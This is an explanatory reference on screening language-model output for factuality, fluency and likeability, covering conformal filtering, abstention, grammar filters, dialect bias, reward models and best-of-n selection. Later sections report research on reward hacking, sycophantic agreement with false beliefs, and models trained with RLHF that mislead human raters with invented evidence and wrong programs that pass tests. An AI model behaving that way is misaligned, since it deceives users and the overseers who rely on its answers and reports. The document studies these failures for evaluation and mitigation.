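A program can check some answers without a source or a vote. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A one-line program gets the correct answer, 1, every time. An approval step can also run candidate code against a set of tests, or use a proof checker to verify every step of mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean.

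These checks are the most reliable ones available, but their scope is narrow. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what the user asked. Most answers contain nothing to run. It still makes sense to use a program to check the parts that can be computed, because language models are poor substitutes for one. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, arithmetic accounted for 43% of the model checkers' errors on mathematical reasoning.

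### Asking another model

The simplest scorer to set up is a language model instructed to rate how likely a claim is to be true. It can do well when the relevant facts are available to it. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models with questions about Monperrus's life. The best model judges then reached an F1 of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1, at spotting errors Monperrus had already identified.

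*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compares ways of setting up such a judge. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a larger model reliably improved the results. A small model trained only to classify whether a document implies a claim did about as well as the large judges, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

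A model that judges correctness without a source document can rely only on its own knowledge, and it may favour text it generated itself. Human raters are not fully reliable either, because they sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

### Deleting claims until the rest is probably true

All these methods produce scores, but a score of 0.8 need not mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to turn almost any score into a stated guarantee by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set an error rate in advance.

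The operator first collects n questions like those users will ask. The generator answers them, software splits each answer into claims, and a scorer rates every claim. People then label each claim as true or false. For each answer, the operator finds the safe threshold, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is just above the highest score given to a false claim.

Next the operator chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% guarantee. The working threshold is the k-th smallest of the n safe thresholds, where

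**k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉**

and the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer. The guarantee is

**P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α**

The proof assumes that the new question and the n labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest of the others is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even with a bad scorer, which only makes the threshold higher.

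Take nine labelled answers with safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.92. A new answer about the deep cut makes five claims, with these scores:

- press hard with a clean cloth (0.95)
- call an ambulance if the bleeding won't stop (0.90)
- raise the arm (0.80)
- leave the broken glass in place (0.70)
- fill the wound with hydrogen peroxide (0.50, and false)

| Guarantee | Threshold | What the user sees |
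|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | All five claims, including the false one |
| 80% | 0.75 | Press hard, call an ambulance, raise the arm |
| 90% | 0.92 | Press hard |
| 95% | None available | Nothing |

With an 80% guarantee, the filter removes the false claim, but also the true warning about the glass. The guarantee covers only the claims that remain, so a dangerous omission does not count as an error. At 95%, the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine thresholds, which does not exist, so the filter has to delete every claim. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled answers.

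Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many contained it. For short biographies, removing roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims raised it by about the same amount.

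### What the guarantee leaves out

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A system could therefore meet a 95% target by returning nothing 95% of the time and arbitrary text the other 5%.

Something close to this happened in tests by Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They applied the method to systems that search for documents in several stages before answering. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, on Google search questions:

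| Target | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |

The system met the 95% target if empty answers are counted. But the answers that kept some content were hardly more reliable at the 95% target than at 80%, and there were far fewer of them. The scorer is probably the cause, because it measured how closely a claim resembled a relevant document, and a false claim can resemble one very closely. The same model did much better on trivia questions at the 95% target, where 48% of answers kept some content and 95% of those were fully supported. Each test used only 60 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

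The assumption that new questions resemble the labelled ones matters just as much. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from other models, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Including similar false claims among the labelled examples restored it to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. An operator who changes the generator, or whose users start asking about new subjects, therefore needs new labels.

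Even with matching data, the guarantee is an average over all questions and all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn. With sets as small as those of Mohri and Hashimoto, the result for a single set typically varied by about 9 percentage points. A 90% average can also combine 98% on easy subjects with 70% on hard ones. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with separate guarantees for groups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives guarantees by group, and notes that a filter can satisfy them while keeping very few claims.

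Other work adapts the method to reasoning, where deleting one step may leave later ones without a basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem, and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) incorporates calibration into the scorer's training. None of these changes lets a filter add a missing fact, so how much of a good answer survives still depends on the quality of the scorer.

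### Declining to answer

A generator can avoid an error by writing "I don't know" instead of guessing. A factuality scorer will always approve that answer because it makes no false claim, so a system that shows the highest-scoring candidate may show "I don't know" too often.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. In the accompanying paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, which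 favours models that guess.

In an example from their 2026 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the same short factual questions and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

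**p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)**

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The four models in the agreement test did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But at 75% and at 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering at all. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the agreement filter raised every model's score, whereas under ordinary grading it had lowered their accuracy.

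The proposal addresses only wrong answers that are guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions, and can do so confidently. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real questions, and that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out answers such as "probably 1902".

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) poses a more direct challenge by testing whether models follow a stated threshold at all. The main test used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point, so the wording had a large effect and the number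 almost none. Larger models may do better, as the four in the 2026 paper did to some extent. *I-CALM* (2026) stated rewards and penalties in ordinary prompts and, according to Moon, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty.

An operator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as an approval step does. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the estimate into a realistic probability, and kept only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown. This filter clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when the labels came from the test questions themselves. It did worse than the instruction at 75% when the labels came from a different set of trivia questions, so it too depends on labelled examples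 that match what users ask.

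## Screening for grammar and fluency

Grammar is easier to check than truth because the scorer usually needs only the text. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction for machine translation. A reader can tell whether a translation is grammatical and natural without seeing the original, but needs the original to notice omissions or reversed meanings. Fluency scorers are therefore relatively inexpensive to run.

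### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text in order and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

**perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)**

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Here are three short sentences with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token:

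| Sentence | Probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press hard on the cut | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Press hard on cut the | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.000001 | 15.8 |
| Press hard on the laceration | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 15.8 |

Bad grammar makes text less predictable, but so do names, technical terms and jokes. A scrambled sentence can therefore get the same predictability score as a correct one with a rare medical word.

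Very low perplexity can also be a bad sign. Once a model has written the same phrase five times, the sixth is easy to predict, so repetitive text can have extremely low perplexity. *Enterprise to Computer* (Jena, Vashisht and colleagues, 2017) describes a Star Trek chatbot that rejected replies with a perplexity far below or far above that of lines from the series, and showed the user a stock reply or something in Klingon instead.

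### Acceptability classifiers

An acceptability classifier is a model trained on sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The standard English collection is CoLA, which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. Its sentences come mainly from linguistics books and articles. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) gives "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" as an example of an acceptable sentence and "Maryann should leaving" as an example of an unacceptable one.

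The CoLA labels are uncertain. Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Scanning errors explain only one or two percentage points of that.

Collections in other languages take their errors from different sources. *NoCoLA* (2023) uses Norwegian errors from texts by second-language learners, and *DaLA* (2025) bases its Danish ones on errors found in real use. The source matters because a classifier learns to catch the kinds of error in its training data. It can also miss errors that are common in the text its underlying model was trained on. In *QFrCoLA* (2025), a test for Quebec French, the trained classifiers did worst on anglicisms, probably because anglicisms are common in that text.

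### Filtering before ranking

*Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) is the main experiment on grammar filters for chatbots. It studied systems that turn weather data into sentences, at a time when generators were much weaker. Four generators each wrote up to three responses for every scenario, such as heavy snow in London at 32 degrees. Crowdworkers judged about 33,000 responses and found 44% of them ungrammatical. Typical errors were "an 61 percent chance" and "scattered clouds skies".

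The researchers had a simple language model rank the candidates by probability and took the top one. They then repeated the test with a trained classifier that removed ungrammatical candidates before the ranking.

| Design | Top response ungrammatical | Top response semantically incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Filtering, then ranking | 2.4% | 0.75% |

Better ranking could have closed only part of the gap, because in 12% of scenarios no candidate was grammatical and the ranker had to pick one anyway. With a filter, the product can instead show a fallback such as "Here's your weather forecast" with a card of figures.

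The filter was trained only to judge grammar, but it also removed most of the responses that conveyed the weather data incorrectly, probably because garbled sentences often left information out. Challa and colleagues warn that a grammar filter alone is not enough to ensure correctness.

Of the responses the classifier approved, 98% were grammatical (precision), but it approved only 72.8% of the grammatical ones (recall). On the 6,625 test responses, this works out to about 57 wrongly approved and 1,040 wrongly blocked.

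Recall also varied by generator. At 98% precision, the filter approved 96.8% of the grammatical responses from one neural generator, but only 9.8% of those from a generator that reused sentences people had written. The reused sentences had faults such as spelling mistakes, and rarely had the repeated words typical of neural generators. The base rate probably contributed too. About 63% of the reused sentences in the test were ungrammatical, compared with 31% of the neural generator's responses, so the filter had to be much stricter to reach the same precision.

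A classifier trained on essays by students learning English never exceeded 56.8% precision on the weather responses, lower than the 57.8% that approving every response would have given. The students' mistakes, such as "will includes", differed from those of the generators, which wrote "with cloudy skies with snow showers" or left out the word "degrees". Adding the essays to the weather training data cut the filter's recall from 71.9% to 52.5%.

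### Where grammar filters are still useful

Current models rarely make grammatical mistakes in English, and even the model that Welbl and colleagues tested in 2021 seldom did. If 1% of a modern generator's answers were ungrammatical and the 2019 filter kept its error rates, then in 10,000 answers it would catch about 98 of the 100 ungrammatical ones and block about 2,690 of the 9,900 grammatical ones.

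Grammar filters make more sense for small models that run on a phone, and for languages with less training text. *Challenges in Translating Technical Lectures* (2026) examined machine translations of lectures into Indian languages. Grammatical errors ranged from almost none in one language to three or more per 200 words in another. Translations of humanities and life sciences lectures had more grammatical errors than those of computing lectures.

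Simple rules can detect some faults. A program can count repeated phrases, or identify the language of each sentence to catch an answer that switches languages. Output that another program will read, such as computer code or a form, also needs checking, because one misplaced character can make it unusable.

### Rules applied during writing

A system can prevent some of these errors while the generator is writing. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a formal grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid output. Before each token, the software excludes any choice that could not lead to a valid output. For example, if a data format requires a colon after a field name, the generator can write only a colon there.

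A formal grammar cannot express every requirement, such as that a program use only operations that exist. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) addresses this with "prefix filters", short programs that detect an error from the opening of an output. The researchers collected between 50 and 500 outputs from a model, used a checker such as a compiler to find the invalid ones, and grouped these by type of error. A larger model then wrote filters for each group, and the researchers kept only those that rarely rejected valid samples. During generation, the system abandons an output as soon as a filter detects an error, rules out that opening and starts again.

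The tests covered code, chemical structures and summaries that must not reveal names, but not English grammar. In one case, the share of valid programs in the language TypeScript rose from 16% to 70%. For the smallest model tested, however, each TypeScript program took about ten times as many tokens as before. A more capable model, Gemma 3 12B, already wrote valid programs 95% of the time. That left too few errors to learn from, and the filters brought no significant gain.

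Like the weather filter, prefix filters depend on the generator. One filter rejected any output that began with whitespace. This was safe for the small model it was made for, because that model's outputs were almost always empty when they began this way. Gemma often starts a valid program with a new line, so the same filter would block many of its good answers.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model use a particular English construction, rather than to remove grammatical errors. For example, a language learner might be practising "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The system writes several versions of a sentence in parallel, and a short program scores each one as it grows. From time to time, the system drops unpromising versions and copies promising ones. A stricter check then tests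 the finished sentences. This approximates the same mix of answers as filtering finished sentences, p(y) · a(y) / Z, but wastes less work on sentences that are already failing.

With eight versions to choose from instead of one, a very small model used the target construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. An earlier study had reached 96% with a model 140 times larger. Speed limits the method, because with 32 versions the largest model tested wrote 60 words a minute, and second-language learners read an estimated 70 to 90. The software and teaching materials the method relies on are also available mainly for English, where grammar filters are least needed.

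### Dialect and second-language writing

A grammar score depends on whose grammar the scorer has learned. African American English has consistent rules of its own, which allow forms such as "ain't nobody". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared tweets in this dialect with versions in standard American English that Google's Gemini had written. The researchers split each text in two and measured the perplexity of the second part in six openly available models:

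| Model | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |

With Phi-4 as the scorer, a perplexity threshold of 60 would approve typical standard text and reject typical text in African American English. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, since text written by Gemini is probably more predictable than real tweets in any variety of English. But even after an opening in African American English, all six models gave the standard continuation a lower perplexity. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect.

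This matters most when a user wants dialogue in dialect or help with their own writing. Other scorers, including harm filters, have similar biases. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in this dialect and often scored them lower than standard ones.

People who write English as a second language can lose their own phrasing if the approval step edits text instead of blocking it. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) gives the example of a learner who wrote "most of learners searches". Minimal editing corrected the grammar and kept much of the sentence structure. A language model also rephrased correct passages and removed some of the writer's repeated uses of "As we know", which may reflect Indian English.

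When the scorer is a general language model, its instructions can reduce or worsen this bias. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a fluency scale from 0 to 4, on which grammatical text that "lacks the nuance or style of a native speaker" gets a 3. A threshold of 4 would therefore block correct sentences. The instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* are better because they tell the judge not to penalise informal or colloquial prose if it is grammatical and easy to read. An operator would still need to say which dialects count as grammatical.

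### Readers take fluency as a sign of truth

In the weather study, answers with bad grammar were often wrong as well. A grammar filter removes that warning sign, so any false answers that remain read as fluently as the true ones.

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how errors affect trust in machine translation. They showed 89 people translated news passages, each followed by a correct human translation. After three good passages, one group saw a clumsy translation, and its average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. Another group saw a fluent translation with the wrong meaning, and its trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significant compared with a control group. This was a small pilot with one example of each error, and some readers may not have noticed that the fluent translation had misled them.

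Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared false answers with ungrammatical ones directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several deliberately flawed versions. One fluent answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Another gave sensible advice in broken English. Judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate. For answers of about 100 words, the ratings were:

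| Judges | Fluent, major factual errors | Correct, grammatical errors | Expected win rate of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1025 | 1015 | 51% |
| Experts | 892 | 1108 | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 861 | 771 | 63% |
| Claude 1 | 979 | 904 | 61% |

Crowdworkers were almost indifferent between the correct answer and the false one, and both models preferred the false one. Only the experts, who all had at least a master's degree, clearly preferred the correct answer, though they judged just 200 pairs. Asking for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language made GPT-4 much better at judging accuracy but did not significantly help the crowdworkers.

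Those two models are long out of date, but human judges still have the same weakness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) attributes it to fluency taking less effort to judge than factual accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes let factual errors pass because they rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness.

Readers do notice many errors, however. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated true health information as significantly more credible than false information in every format. *But it sounded confident* found that people often recognised wrong medical advice and that confident wording had little effect on them.

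The evidence on conversational style is mixed. The health study found no overall increase in credibility when the information appeared as a chatbot's answer. But *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports that, in two experiments with 1,222 people, participants found the same content more credible when it was presented conversationally, even though half of the topics contained errors.

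Using a system does not necessarily correct misplaced trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people came to trust helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time, but only when they got outside feedback on whether the answers were right.

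## Screening for likeability and politeness

A likeability scorer learns from people's choices to estimate how much users will like an answer. People can favour a fluent false answer over a clumsy true one, and the scorer learns these mistakes too. Operators usually use the score for best-of-n ranking instead of comparing it with a threshold.

### Turning choices into a score

A developer shows people two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

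**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))**

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three quarters of people prefer the friendly peroxide answer to the correct but graphic one, the best-fitting gap is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

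The score therefore reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not their reasons. The prediction depends only on score differences between answers to the same question, so a score of 2 may not mean the same thing for different questions. This makes reward scores better suited to ranking candidates than to a fixed threshold.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites a reward model with 52 billion parameters that correctly predicted about 72% of crowdworkers' choices, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors are probably due to people disagreeing with each other.

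Politeness is narrower than likeability, and a program can measure it without collecting any choices. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used a small language model to calculate how probable a text is after "The friend said", divided by how probable it is after "The stranger said". A higher ratio means a warmer text. The ratio measures only tone, so the peroxide answer would probably score well.

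### The case for screening by preference

Rude or confusing answers can harm users even when they are accurate. A user who feels mocked may stop reading before the instruction to call an ambulance. The vague answer about the cut is harmless, true and grammatical, so the approval step can rank it below a useful answer only by using a preference score.

People's choices carry information about quality. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose the more truthful answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes users' ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

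Warmth is also valuable in itself in some conversations. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on warmly worded answers. The model's average score for counselling answers, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 3.47 to 4.28.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, showing only the highest-scoring of n candidates multiplies that answer's share of the output by n · uⁿ⁻¹. With four candidates, the highest-scoring answers become four times as common and mid-ranked ones half as common. With 64, the highest-scoring answers become 64 times as common and mid-ranked ones practically disappear.

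Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that users see gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator's original output:

**log n − (n − 1)/n**

For n = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits. An accept-or-reject filter that approved 53% of candidates would shift the output equally far. For n = 64, it is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits, equivalent to a filter that approves 4%.

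*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose that a generator can write just two answers, each half of the time. Selection can at most show the better one every time, which is a shift of one bit, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with most long answers.

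Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer chosen from n candidates outscores a single random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for four candidates and 98.5% for 64. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few candidates, while the computation needed to generate candidates rises in proportion to n.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, only half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, though sampling more answers still helps. But if a few bad answers get extremely high scores, sampling more answers makes picking one of them more likely, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

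Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then used the small models to pick the best of n answers and had the gold model rate the results. If d is the square root of the divergence given by the formula above, the gain in gold score followed

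**R = d(α − βd)**

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, it looks like this:

| Candidates (n) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 |

Here the peak comes at about 43 candidates. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the cost and improves quality by almost nothing.

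Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the selection, but its quality peaked at about the same point.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

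**√min(log M, K)**

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence allowed. More data therefore lets an operator use more candidates, but the returns diminish quickly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Several remedies reduce over-optimisation without removing it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance, so the choice depends less on a single score that may be wrong. A robotics study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), tested this method with 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

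Combining several reward models also helps, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), it does not eliminate the problem. The paper proposes making the reward estimates more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

An operator can also have people rate the answers chosen at several values of n and use the value with the highest ratings. This catches cases where the reward model predicts people's preferences badly, but not cases where people prefer a wrong answer.

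### Preferring agreement to correction

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts do not justify it. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether reward models and people encourage it. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. They compared answers that corrected the mistake with persuasive answers that agreed with the user.

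The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually won, but it lost 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and the agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

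Selection by the same reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy. When it was used to select from up to 32 ordinary answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy further by adding a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation given to the reward model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) help explain these mixed results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

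Average scores can hide the risk of selecting from many candidates, because selection depends on the highest scores. Suppose a generator has ten equally likely answers, of which two agree with a false belief and eight correct it. If the two agreeing answers rank first and last, they have the same average rank as the eight corrections. Without selection, 20% of users see an agreeing answer. When users see the highest-ranked of four candidates, 34% do, and with 64 candidates, 99.9% do.

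Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman, whom they cite, had earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. But the system has to detect agreement reliably and identify which beliefs are false, so it still needs a way to check correctness.

The underlying human bias may be fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a website that compares models, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable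 one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. But Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured agreement when users were wrong about moral or personal matters, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. So it matters a great deal whose choices an operator uses. Even a weak bias can have a large effect when best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer.

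Using a language model as the judge instead of people does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. A small model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

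### Raters who approve wrong answers

Developers also use reward models to train generators to write answers that score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

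The raters approved more of the output after training, but its correctness hardly improved. The table shows how often they approved output that was wrong:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on evaluations of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

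The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students even spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones.

When Wen and colleagues trained models to maximise actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. The models were small by today's standards and the raters were short of time, but the result suggests that an operator should not use the same quick human ratings both to choose answers and to confirm that the choices are good.

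### Does a warmer style cause errors?

The warmth experiment mentioned at the start of this reference comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in 2026. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

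The warm models' error rate on unmodified questions averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who felt down said that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether the training itself caused the errors. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without the extra training, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

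Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They trained three models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations, once with the original wording and once with warm rewriting. The original wording often did at least as much damage as the warm version. For example, the Llama model's accuracy on common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either version. They attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between casual conversations and the test questions.

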